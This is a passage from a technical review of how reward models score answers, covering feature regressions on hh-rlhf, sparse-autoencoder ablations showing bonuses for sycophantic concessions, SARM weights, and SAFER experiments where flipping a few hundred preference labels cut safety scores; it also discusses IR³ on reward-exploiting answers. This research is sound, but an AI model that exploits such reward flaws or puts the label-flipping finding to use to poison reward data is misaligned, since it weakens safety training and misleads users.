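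| Feature | Coefficient, chosen answer | Coefficient, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10.9 | −7.9 |
| Harmless | 8.2 | −9.2 |
| Sentiment | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Helpful | −0.9 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Breaks privacy | −5.4 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| Manipulative | 2.2 (not significant) | −7.0 |

They conclude that harmlessness had an effect through both chosen and rejected answers, and helpfulness through rejected answers only. This is the closest the study comes to reporting an asymmetry, but it isn't one between good and bad content, because chosen answers can be harmful and most rejected answers are harmless and helpful.

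The angle also depends on where zero falls on the score scale. Suppose both answers in a pair score −1 in the first reward model, and the rejected one falls to −2 in the second. The point turns by 18 degrees counterclockwise. With 3 added to every score, the same change turns it by 18 degrees clockwise, although the gap between the answers is the same as before. In the second reward model, both scores were negative in 53% of the pairs and both were positive in 28%, so a turn in the same direction can mean opposite things in different pairs. The paper's formula doesn't give a direction, because it uses the arccosine, which is never negative. The researchers discuss negative shifts, so they presumably calculated a signed angle.

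The first regression avoids this problem. It uses the same labels for both reward models, so the change in a coefficient shows how training on hh-rlhf altered the score gap associated with that feature. The gap grew by 2.94 points for harmlessness and by only 0.29 for helpfulness. But the first reward model already favoured helpful answers and scored harmless ones too low, so training had far more to correct on harmlessness. The figures measure how much training changed the scores, not how sensitive the finished model is to each feature.

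A third regression used the labels to predict when the second reward model would disagree with the rater. Disagreement was more common if the rejected answer was helpful and less common if the chosen answer was, so the supposed one-sided effect of helpfulness doesn't appear here. Helpfulness mattered about as much as harmlessness for both answers.

### Agreement with raters and changes of tone

The first reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in 57% of the pairs, and the second did so in 74%. The second had trained on these pairs, so it might agree less often with the rater's choices on new ones. In 8% of the pairs, the first model agreed with the rater and the second didn't.

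Some of the disagreement may be due to doubtful choices by raters. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured the rater's chosen answer in 86% of pairs where both reward models agreed with the rater, and in 34% of pairs where both disagreed. In many pairs, neither answer is clearly better. In one, a user asks whether he may put bullet holes in a Chinese flag. One reply says "Sure" but suggests that he find another way to express himself. The other tells him to stop asking questions about the United States government.

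To test the effect of tone, the researchers had another language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600, without changing their meaning. They kept the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch from agreeing to disagreeing with the rater rose by a factor of 1.13 if the chosen answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 if the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text uses "chosen" in both cases, but the second coefficient is for rejected answers.) The coefficients in the appendix give smaller factors, 1.12 and 1.10.

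In this test, losing some positive tone mattered about as much as gaining some. That is mild evidence against an asymmetry in how reward models react to tone, but the test counts reversals in ranking, not changes in score. It also mixes answers that went from positive to neutral with answers that went from neutral to negative. Studies that rewrite answers to change one feature at a time can separate these cases.

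### How noisy labels could create an asymmetry

The researchers had two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. Their labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, the labels sometimes did not correlate at all. The smaller models may be worse at the task, but the disagreement makes the labels for those two features doubtful.

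Random errors in a label usually pull its coefficient towards zero, because they mix answers that have the feature with answers that don't. If the labels for sentiment and eloquence are noisier than those for harmlessness, the rewards for a pleasant tone and good style will look too small next to the penalty for harm. The regression could then show an asymmetry that the reward model doesn't have.

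One coefficient also suggests that the labels influence one another. It belongs to a feature that describes the quality of the *user's* vocabulary. If both conversations in a pair contain the same user messages, this label should be the same for both, and the fixed effect should absorb it. Yet the coefficient is 0.21 and significant, so GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the user's words apparently depended partly on the assistant's reply.

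Length is another possible confounder, because the 19 properties don't include it. If helpful and eloquent answers tend to be longer, some of their imprint may be a reward for length.

### Letting an algorithm find the features

Revel and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to label. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) avoids this by having a language model propose principles that could explain raters' choices in preference pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a list of features and represents each input with only a few of them. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's in each pair, and trained the autoencoder on the differences. It learned 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. GPT-5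 then described each feature, and a smaller version of GPT-5 checked the descriptions on other pairs.

Revel and colleagues' regression predicts which answer the rater chose, holding the difference in length constant. It therefore describes the data that reward models learn from, not the reward models' own scores. In hh-rlhf, the dataset they used, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by the same amount. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7 points. These effects are correlations, and the features aren't matched for strength.

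Other datasets reward different things:

- On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots, a refusal lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, and avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14.
- On Reddit, raters favoured answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms. In Community Alignment, a dataset with a wide range of opinions and topics, raters disfavoured such answers.
- Also in Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues attribute this mainly to prompts for which sustainability was irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

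A reward model can learn such preferences even when they favour harmful content. Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly contrasted a refusal with unsafe content. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the benchmark. So whether a reward model penalises harmful content at all can depend on a small part of its training data.

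The automatic methods find different features. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

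Newer work on reward models themselves has focused on superficial cues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, tested them on altered answers and identified six likely biases. Further training on data built from such biases made reward models more robust to them. *BiasReducer* starts from seven fixed attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Most of these are stylistic, so correcting for them reveals little about how strongly a reward model reacts to an insult compared with a kind remark.

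## Switching features off inside a preference model

Revel and colleagues' regression coefficients are correlations, because answers that differ in one labelled feature also differ in unlabelled ones. A more direct test is to keep the text fixed, remove a feature from the reward model's internal activity and measure how the score changes. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann did this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, using a reward model (they call it a preference model) built on GPT-J, an early open language model with about 6 billion parameters.

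The study found features with large effects in both directions. Some of the features that lowered the score represented harmless content, and some that raised it represented flattery. The study didn't compare the sizes of the two groups, so it doesn't show whether penalties exceed rewards.

### From internal activity to readable features

Each layer of the GPT-J model represents every token in a text as a list of about 4,000 numbers. A single number rarely stands for anything recognizable. One explanation is that the network represents each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and uses only a few concepts at a time. This would let it store far more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions.

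Its encoder turns the list h into a much longer list f, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h from the few entries that aren't zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d_i is the direction of one feature, and f_i, its activation, is how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder learns W, b, c and the directions by minimizing

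loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the features it uses. If there is only one feature, its true strength is 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest when the activation f is 0.5. Subtracting the feature at that activation would remove only half of it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed a "gated" encoder to avoid this. One part determines which features are active, another estimates how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first.

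Riggs and Brinkmann trained a gated autoencoder on each of six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), with about 32,000 features per layer. The training text was about 125 million tokens from web pages and from hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dialogues that Revel and colleagues also used.

### Measuring a feature's effect on the score

To ablate feature i, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the internal state and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

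h′ = h − f_i d_i

ablation effect = r(h′) − r(h)

Removing a score-lowering feature raises the score, so its effect is positive. Subtracting from the original h rather than the rebuilt ĥ preserves whatever the autoencoder did not capture. The researcher ablates several features at once by subtracting all their contributions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also ablates the same number of random features as a control.

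Ablating 32,000 features one at a time takes at least 32,000 runs of the network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It takes the slope of the score at the feature's current activation and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero:

estimated effect = −f_i × (slope of r at f_i)

A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the slopes for every feature in a layer. Integrated gradients is a slower but usually more accurate version that averages the slope over several points between zero and the current activation:

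estimated effect = −f_i × (average slope between 0 and f_i)

In a made-up example, an insult feature has an activation of 4. Each unit of activation up to 2.5 lowers the score by 2 points, and activation above 2.5 has no added effect. The answer scores −1 with the feature on, so switching it off raises the score to 4.

| Method | Slopes used | Change in score from removing the feature |
|---|---|---|
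| Attribution patching | 0, at activation 4 | −4 × 0 = 0 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | −2, −2, −2 and 0, at activations 0, 1, 2 and 3 | −4 × −1.5 = +6 |
| Ablation | None | 4 − (−1) = +5 |

Attribution patching misses the feature completely because the penalty has already levelled off, leaving a flat slope. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found failures of this kind in language models, and others where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. This matters for measuring asymmetry because a reward model that subtracts the same amount for mild and vicious insults also has a flat slope.

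Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank the candidates, then intervening on the top ones to test them. Riggs and Brinkmann took this approach, estimating every feature's effect with four steps of integrated gradients and then ablating the 300 features with the largest estimates one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the work of ablating all 32,000. Ablation corrects estimates that are too high, but features whose estimates are far too low are never ablated.

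Later studies of language models give a mixed picture of how good the estimates are:

- Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found attribution patching accurate for autoencoder features except in the earliest parts of the network, where it underestimated the effects. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there.
- Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared predicted with actual ablation effects. Gradient estimates got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the output got it right in only 17% to 35%.
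- Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the later layers' response. For a change δ in the internal state, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. They suggest distrusting any estimate that isn't much larger than this term.

A shortcut that needs even less computation is to use the last layer's weights to calculate how much each component contributes directly to the final score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on the attention and feed-forward components of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. It compared the ranking by direct contribution with the ranking by actual effect, measured by swapping a component's activity between the preferred answer and the other one. The rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the direct contributions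 did not show which components mattered.

### Which features lowered and raised the score

Riggs and Brinkmann scored all but the very longest pairs in hh-rlhf and kept the 2,000 with the largest score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. They looked for influential features in those pairs, picked some that seemed interesting, and wrote short test answers to see whether the features worked as expected.

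| Feature | Effect on the score | Result of ablation | Is the feature undesirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | One answer rose from 4.79 to 6.02 | Not if the assistant really doesn't know |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | Most of the gap closed in one test | Usually |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | A gap remained after ablating the top five features | Not if the link is real and useful |
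| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | Much of the bonus disappeared | It is harmless but adds nothing |
| "You're right. I'm wrong." | Raises it | The score fell but stayed well above the plain answer's | Yes, if the user isn't right |

The "I don't know" feature, in layer 12, is most active on the word "know" after "I don't". In one comparison, removing it added 1.23 points to the score of the answer a rater had preferred, multiplying that answer's predicted odds of beating any other answer by about 3.4. The rejected answer's score didn't change, because the feature wasn't active on it.

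In a test prompt about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a "yo mama" joke. The question is easy, so it is reasonable for "I don't know" to score below "Paris is the capital of France". Ranking it below the joke is harder to defend, though part of that difference comes from punctuation, which also raises this reward model's scores.

The repetition feature responds when the assistant gives the same reply again. Ablating it did not fully remove the penalty for repetition, so the researchers looked for related features and found one that was active on punctuation after repeated text. They then tested ablating both features across five questions and four paraphrases. Scores changed most for exact repeats, slightly for paraphrases, and not at all for unrelated baseline answers. This is the best-controlled result in the study, and it concerns a behavior that most people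 would also mark down.

The autoencoder had learned separate features for pieces of web addresses, such as "https", the slashes and ".com". Answers with made-up addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, which Riggs and Brinkmann call clear misalignment. The example is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a fake link can mislead a user in a way that an irrelevant fact can't. But the features respond to the form of an address, so they would presumably lower the scores of answers with real links too. The model may have learned this from the raters' choices, since a commenter on the post found that web addresses were more common in rejected answers.

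In a test of features that raise the score, the researchers added "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer "France's capital is Paris." The score rose, although nobody had thanked the assistant. Four features contributed to the increase, including one that was active on "No problem" only when a thank-you came before it. Ablating the four features lowered the score a great deal, but in most tests it stayed above the plain answer's score.

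Conceding that the user was right had an even clearer effect. It raised the score on questions about the capital of France, the largest mammal, the number of planets and who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. Riggs and Brinkmann removed only part of this increase by ablating one feature for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right".

Riggs and Brinkmann note that many other score-raising features appeared to reward correct grammar or staying on topic, but say little about them in their post. Features active on famous names and film titles also seemed influential, but the researchers couldn't use them to raise the scores of new answers. Riggs suspects that these features respond to items in a list, not to the names themselves.

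### Were the penalties larger than the rewards?

Unlike a yes/no label, ablation supplies a neutral baseline, the score of the same answer without the feature. A researcher could therefore measure a penalty and a bonus separately. But it is hard to know what this baseline means. Riggs and Brinkmann ask whether removing an exclamation mark feature would correspond to text with a full stop or text with no punctuation. The altered internal state may not correspond to any text.

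As in the study by Revel and colleagues, the features aren't matched for strength. "I don't know" and "You're right" aren't opposite ends of one scale, so a larger effect for either would be weak evidence about good and bad content in general.

Another problem is that the 2,000 pairs, about 1% of the dataset, were the ones with the largest score gaps. Such a sample favours features with rare but large effects over those with common but small ones. If the reward model had a few severe penalties and many modest rewards, the penalties would stand out even if the rewards added up to more. If the researchers ranked pairs by the chosen score minus the rejected score, they would also have left out the pairs in which the model most strongly disagreed with the rater, which are a good place to look for misplaced penalties.

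Ablating features one at a time can hide a large effect when the autoencoder has divided one trait among several features, as it did with web addresses. If it splits undesirable traits more finely than desirable ones, each penalty will look smaller than it is. Ablating the whole group would help, but part of the effect remained even after the researchers ablated five features for web addresses and three for "You're right". The remainder may come from features they missed or from activity the autoencoders couldn't reconstruct. The autoencoders for later layers were worse, and the one for layer 20 had a very large reconstruction error. We can't tell from the measured effects whether penalties are larger than rewards unless the missing share is about the same for both.

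The reward model was weak. In the comments, Riggs describes it as "pretty bad" and reports that chosen answers scored only 1.04 points higher than rejected ones on average. The average gap was 1.36 on the roughly 136,000 training pairs, which excluded the first 20,000. If these figures are right, the model scored rejected answers about a point higher than chosen ones, on average, in the excluded pairs. Its crude behavior may not be typical of stronger reward models.

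Newer work has applied autoencoders to other reward models, but with different aims. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters on safety data and ranked features by how much their activity differed between chosen and rejected answers. This identifies safety-related features but doesn't measure how much each one changes the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for features that make a reward model's judgments inconsistent when text is reworded without changing its meaning. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes the autoencoder part of the reward model.

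### Would reading the answers have found as much?

One commenter asked whether the autoencoders were necessary. A researcher could read high-scoring answers, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", and then lengthen other answers or add the phrase to see whether their scores rise. The commenter said that AI companies already do this and have found strong spurious preferences, such as one for longer answers.

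Riggs replied that features help isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete the final full stop, and the features would show that second change. This helps measurement because an unnoticed change can distort the size of a penalty. But he didn't run the comparison the commenter had in mind, and he doubted that his current method could find spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis.

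Simple inspection would probably have found most of the same things in this reward model, because stock phrases, repetition and web addresses are easy to see in the text. Another commenter called the features "very superficial" and asked whether the autoencoder could detect only simple patterns or the reward model really was that crude. Riggs mostly blamed the model and its training data, and said he would be very surprised if ChatGPT's reward model had the same problems. A third commenter suggested that the model might judge ordinary answers more sensibly than the artificial test answers. Riggs thought this likely for the thank-you example, because he didn't believe the assistant ever thanked itself in the training data.

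Movva and colleagues provide better evidence that autoencoders can discover preferences, since theirs found one that another automatic method had missed. But they applied it to the preference data, so their result doesn't show that looking inside a reward model reveals more than reading the answers it scores.

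## Reward models built from readable features

Riggs and Brinkmann applied autoencoders to an already trained reward model, so they could explain only part of each score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, a reward model that calculates its score directly from an autoencoder's features. Each feature has one positive or negative weight that anyone can read from the model.

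Among the ten weights listed in the paper, the negative ones are on average about a quarter larger in magnitude than the positive ones. This doesn't settle whether the model reacts more strongly to undesirable content, because the researchers picked these examples from about 65,000 features, and a weight doesn't measure how much a feature changes the score of a real answer.

### Putting the autoencoder inside the reward model

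The researchers started from two Llama 3 language models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity halfway through each model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They took only the activity at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that describe the sentence as a whole.

The autoencoder for the larger model has 65,536 features, 16 for each number in the internal state. It keeps the 192 most active features and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

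In the second stage, the researchers discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder and gave each feature a weight. The score depends on the features at the last token of the answer:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_M f_M

Here f_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. The weights and the remaining layers were then trained on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual loss.

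No layers come between the features and the score, so switching off feature i changes the score by exactly −w_i f_i, without the errors of attribution patching. The meaning of a feature is less certain, because the layers below the encoder keep changing in the second stage of training and the feature may end up responding to different text than it did at first. GPT-4o described the features using texts that activated them after this training.

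The researchers compared SARM with other models on RewardBench 2.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall score | Safety | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 27 | 72.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| SARM-4B with a random encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
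| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 55.6 |

SARM-4B, built from the larger Llama model, had the highest overall score by a small margin. It did worse than the Skywork model on safety, and its overall lead over that model came mostly from questions with several right answers. The drop with a random encoder suggests that the learned features help. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained on the same pairs, so it doesn't show whether making the score readable reduced accuracy.

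### Features with positive and negative weights

The researchers labeled features positive or negative according to whether their activity aligned with human preferences, then checked the weights. The sign of each feature's weight matched its label in all ten published examples.

| Feature | GPT-4o's description | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 |
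| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| 57250 | Numerical problem-solving | +3.51 |
| 30565 | Instructions for illegal acts | −5.46 |
| 11941 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

The negative weights average −7.4 and the positive ones +6.0, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. However, the feature descriptions match their example texts only loosely. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include a bar joke about national stereotypes and advice on living under an alias. "Ethical considerations" is active on a stock offer to answer further questions, so part of its positive weight may reward a polite ending. The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming"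 and "general advice".

The conference version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* illustrates the design with three more features. Two of them, apparently for profanity and for getting around restrictions, have weights of −0.58 and −0.51 on the table's scale. The third, apparently for compliments, has a weight of +0.11. The penalties are about five times the size of the bonus, but all three weights are much smaller than those in the table. The weight for profanity is about a fifteenth of the weight for derogatory language.

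One reason may be that the profanity feature is also active on harmless text, such as a sentence about deciding to stop swearing. Another may be that its activations are larger, so a small weight could still produce a large penalty.

### Weight, activation and frequency

A weight is the change in score per unit of activation, but a unit of activation isn't a unit of insult or kindness. A feature's contribution to a particular answer is its weight multiplied by its activation. The effect on a chatbot's training also depends on how often the feature is active, since training compares answers to the same prompt. If a feature contributes c points when active and is active in a share p of those answers, the standard deviation of its contribution is

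spread = |c| × √(p(1 − p))

The spread is zero if the feature is active in none or all of the answers, and largest if it is active in half of them. The following numbers are made up.

| Feature | Weight | Activation when active | Contribution | Share of answers | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | −0.0008 | 500 | −0.40 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Practical advice | +0.0004 | 2,000 | +0.80 | 30% | 0.37 |
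| Correct spelling | +0.0006 | 3,000 | +1.80 | 100% | 0 |

The insult feature has the largest weight but contributes the least to the reward. Correct spelling contributes the most, but it has no effect on training because every answer gets the same bonus for it. Practical advice has half the weight of the insult feature, yet it accounts for about nine times as much of the variation in reward between answers.

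How often the penalty applies also depends on which chatbot wrote the answers. Insults may be rare because earlier training removed them, and a chatbot without that training would trigger the penalty more often. Even a rare penalty matters for an individual answer, because an insult here lowers its score by 0.40 points.

The insult feature's contribution may differ from the full effect of adding an insult. Only 192 features can be active at once, so adding the insult can deactivate another feature and remove its contribution.

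### Comparing the two halves of the weights

The paper doesn't give a count of positive and negative weights. *SARM*, an online demo of the model by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, lets visitors score their own answers but shows only the total score. The team has also released its code and a trained model, so anyone could count the weights or add up the positive and negative parts separately.

Such a count would mean little, partly because the signs of the weights depend on an arbitrary zero. Suppose someone adds the same amount c to every weight:

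(w₁ + c)f₁ + … + (w_M + c)f_M = r + c(f₁ + … + f_M)

Adding the same number to every weight changes the scores of two answers equally if they have the same total activation, so the loss stays the same. Total activation varies between answers, so the training data restrict the signs of the weights to some extent. But if it varies only a little, many combinations of positive and negative weights would fit the raters' choices almost equally well. Adding 6 × 10⁻⁴ to every weight would turn two of the five negative weights in the table positive.

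A proper comparison would start by having people label the features as desirable or undesirable without seeing the weights. The researcher would leave out "dead" features, which are almost never active, and measure how much the rest contribute in real answers relative to a neutral baseline. The researcher would also have to add together features that respond to the same trait, like those for web addresses in Riggs and Brinkmann's study. Finally, the raters would have to judge the good and bad traits to be about equally strong.

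Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, carry out part of this procedure for a different purpose. They wanted to find features that give undeserved bonuses, so they inferred a reward function from a chatbot's answers before and after RLHF and broke it down with an autoencoder. For each feature, they averaged the contribution w_i f_i over a set of answers known to have exploited the reward, then compared it with the usual contribution:

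index = (average contribution in exploiting answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

This index accounts for activation and frequency, but it would need changes to measure an asymmetry. Dividing by each feature's own standard deviation hides the size of its effect. If a feature's average contribution rises from 0.02 to 0.06 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, its index is 4. If another's rises from 1 to 2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, its index is only 2, although the effect on the score is 25 times as large. Beigi and colleagues also treat features that lower the score in such answers as legitimate, so they flag only features with a positive average contribution and can't identify an excessive penalty.

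SARM is a new reward model, so its weights don't show how the reward models already in use treat the same content. For ordinary reward models, Nadaf proposes calculating how closely each feature's direction matches the weights of the final layer and checking whether a few features dominate, but he lists this as an experiment still to run. The measure would have the same limitations as SARM's weights, and it would also ignore any layers between the autoencoder and the score. *SteerRM* (2026) uses autoencoder features to correct biases in existing reward models without retraining them.

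### Turning up a safety feature

Changing one feature and rescoring the same answers avoids some of the problems with reading weights. To choose a feature, the SARM team used the method Shi and colleagues developed for SAFER. It adds up a feature's activations over all the chosen answers in a safety dataset (a_i) and over all the rejected ones (b_i), then calculates

s_i = (a_i − b_i) / (a_i + b_i + C)

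C is the average of a + b over all features and keeps rare features from ranking too high. For instance, with C = 100, totals of 80 and 20 give a score of 0.30, while totals of 4 and 1 give only 0.03. A positive s means the feature is more active in chosen answers.

The SARM team multiplied the weight of the feature with the highest s by a constant, which the paper doesn't specify. This clearly raised the scores of the preferred answers to safety prompts in RewardBench 2, but hardly changed the scores of any other answers, including the rejected answers to safety prompts.

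The upward shift is expected, because multiplying the weight by m changes each score by (m − 1)w_i f_i, so raising a positive weight must raise the score wherever the feature is active. The test shows that the feature was active mainly in safe answers to safety prompts. The researchers didn't test a feature for harmful content in the same way, so there is no penalty to compare with this bonus. They also pooled the rejected safety answers with everything else, which could hide a change in those answers' scores.

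Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on their own reward models, which have many layers between the autoencoder and the score. They multiplied the activation of a feature for refusing harmful requests by five. This raised the chosen answers' scores by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. Multiplying by five adds four times the usual activation, so if the effect is roughly linear, the feature normally adds about 0.26 points to a safe answer. That would raise the predicted chance of beating an otherwise equally good answer from 50% to 56%. Like the earlier test, this one covered only a desirable feature.

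The sign of s can be misleading about whether a feature represents safe or unsafe content. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, has s = 0.59, so it was at least 3.8 times as active in chosen answers as in rejected ones. But GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. The feature most likely responds to the topic of harm, which also comes up when a chatbot explains a refusal. A description such as "harmful content" therefore isn't enough to count a feature as undesirable.

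### Flipping and discarding preference pairs

SAFER also uses the features to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top-ranked features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. They scored each answer by adding the activations of its "safe" features, subtracting those of its "unsafe" features, and dividing the result by the answer's length. A pair ranked high if the chosen answer scored well above the rejected one.

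They then changed the training data, which contained about 102,000 pairs, and trained new reward models from the same language models. Flipping a pair means swapping its "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter model on the safety and chat questions of the original RewardBench.

| Change to the data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
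| Flip 0.5%, selected by features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Flip 5%, selected by features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Flip 5%, selected by the reward model's score gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Flip 5%, selected by GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| Flip 5%, selected at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Discard 4%, selected by features | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| Discard 4%, selected at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |

Flipping about 500 pairs lowered the safety score by 9 points without much effect on the chat score. For the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, flipping 5% of the pairs lowered the safety score from 94.9 to 75.1, while the chat score rose slightly.

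The evidence that cleaning the data helps is weaker. Discarding the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety score by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. But flipping 0.5% of the pairs at random also raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.9 points and its chat score by 2.5, presumably by chance. Gains of one or two points may not be reliable without repeated training runs.

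The comparison with GPT-4o-mini helps show whether looking inside a reward model reveals more than reading the answers. The features were much better at selecting pairs that affected safety, though a different prompt for GPT-4o-mini might have narrowed the difference.

None of this shows whether the reward model reacts more strongly to unsafe content than to safe content, because the ranking combines both groups of features. Researchers could rank the pairs by the unsafe features alone, then by the safe features alone, and flip the same number each time. Even then, the difference in safety scores would measure how the training data affects accuracy, not the size of a penalty.

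### Finished answers mistaken for good ones

A feature that separates good answers from bad ones may represent a difference other than quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed answers to reasoning problems. The answers came from reinforcement learning, and 1,000 had high rewards and 1,000 had low rewards.

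Some of the 16,384 features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. All the features together scored only 0.005. The 0.79 is inflated because the researchers selected the features that best separated the answers and then measured the separation on the same answers.

The features could also have been detecting whether an answer was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward answers were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. In this solution-completeness confound, a feature that detects a proper ending can look like a feature for good reasoning because finished answers tend to get higher rewards.

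To test this, the researchers tried to tell the groups apart with classifiers that did not use an autoencoder. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only the length and whether there was a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer reached 0.70. One that used the words of the answer reached 0.84.

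Completeness may not be the whole explanation. The word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the words and formatting that mark a final answer, and the 0.70 figure varied widely between test splits. But the result shows that a feature's ability to separate high-reward from low-reward answers isn't enough to establish what the feature means.

SARM scores an answer from the features at the answer's last token, so the same confound could affect it. The feature with the largest positive weight in the table is "calculations and programming", and two of its three example texts end with a boxed final answer. Its weight may therefore be partly a bonus for finishing the answer. In safety data, the chosen answer is often a refusal and the rejected one a list of instructions, so the two also differ in length and form.

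If completeness raises the score of most good answers, it could make the bonuses for desirable content look larger than they are. This could be tested by cutting the final sentence from both harmful and harmless answers and measuring the contributions again. A feature that really represents calculation should stay active halfway through a correct solution.

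## Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

A counterfactual rewrite is a version of an answer altered in one feature and ideally in nothing else. Some rewrites are simple, such as cutting the last sentence before scoring the answer again, or changing a single word to replace the name of one group of people with another. But sentiment and helpfulness run through a whole text, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model usually changes other things too.

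*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cancels many of these side effects by rewriting each answer twice. It estimates how much a feature such as positive sentiment changes the score on average. Like a yes/no label, it can't show how much of the difference is a penalty and how much is a reward. Adding a neutral version of each answer could show this, but no one appears to have published such a test.

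### Why comparing averages misleads

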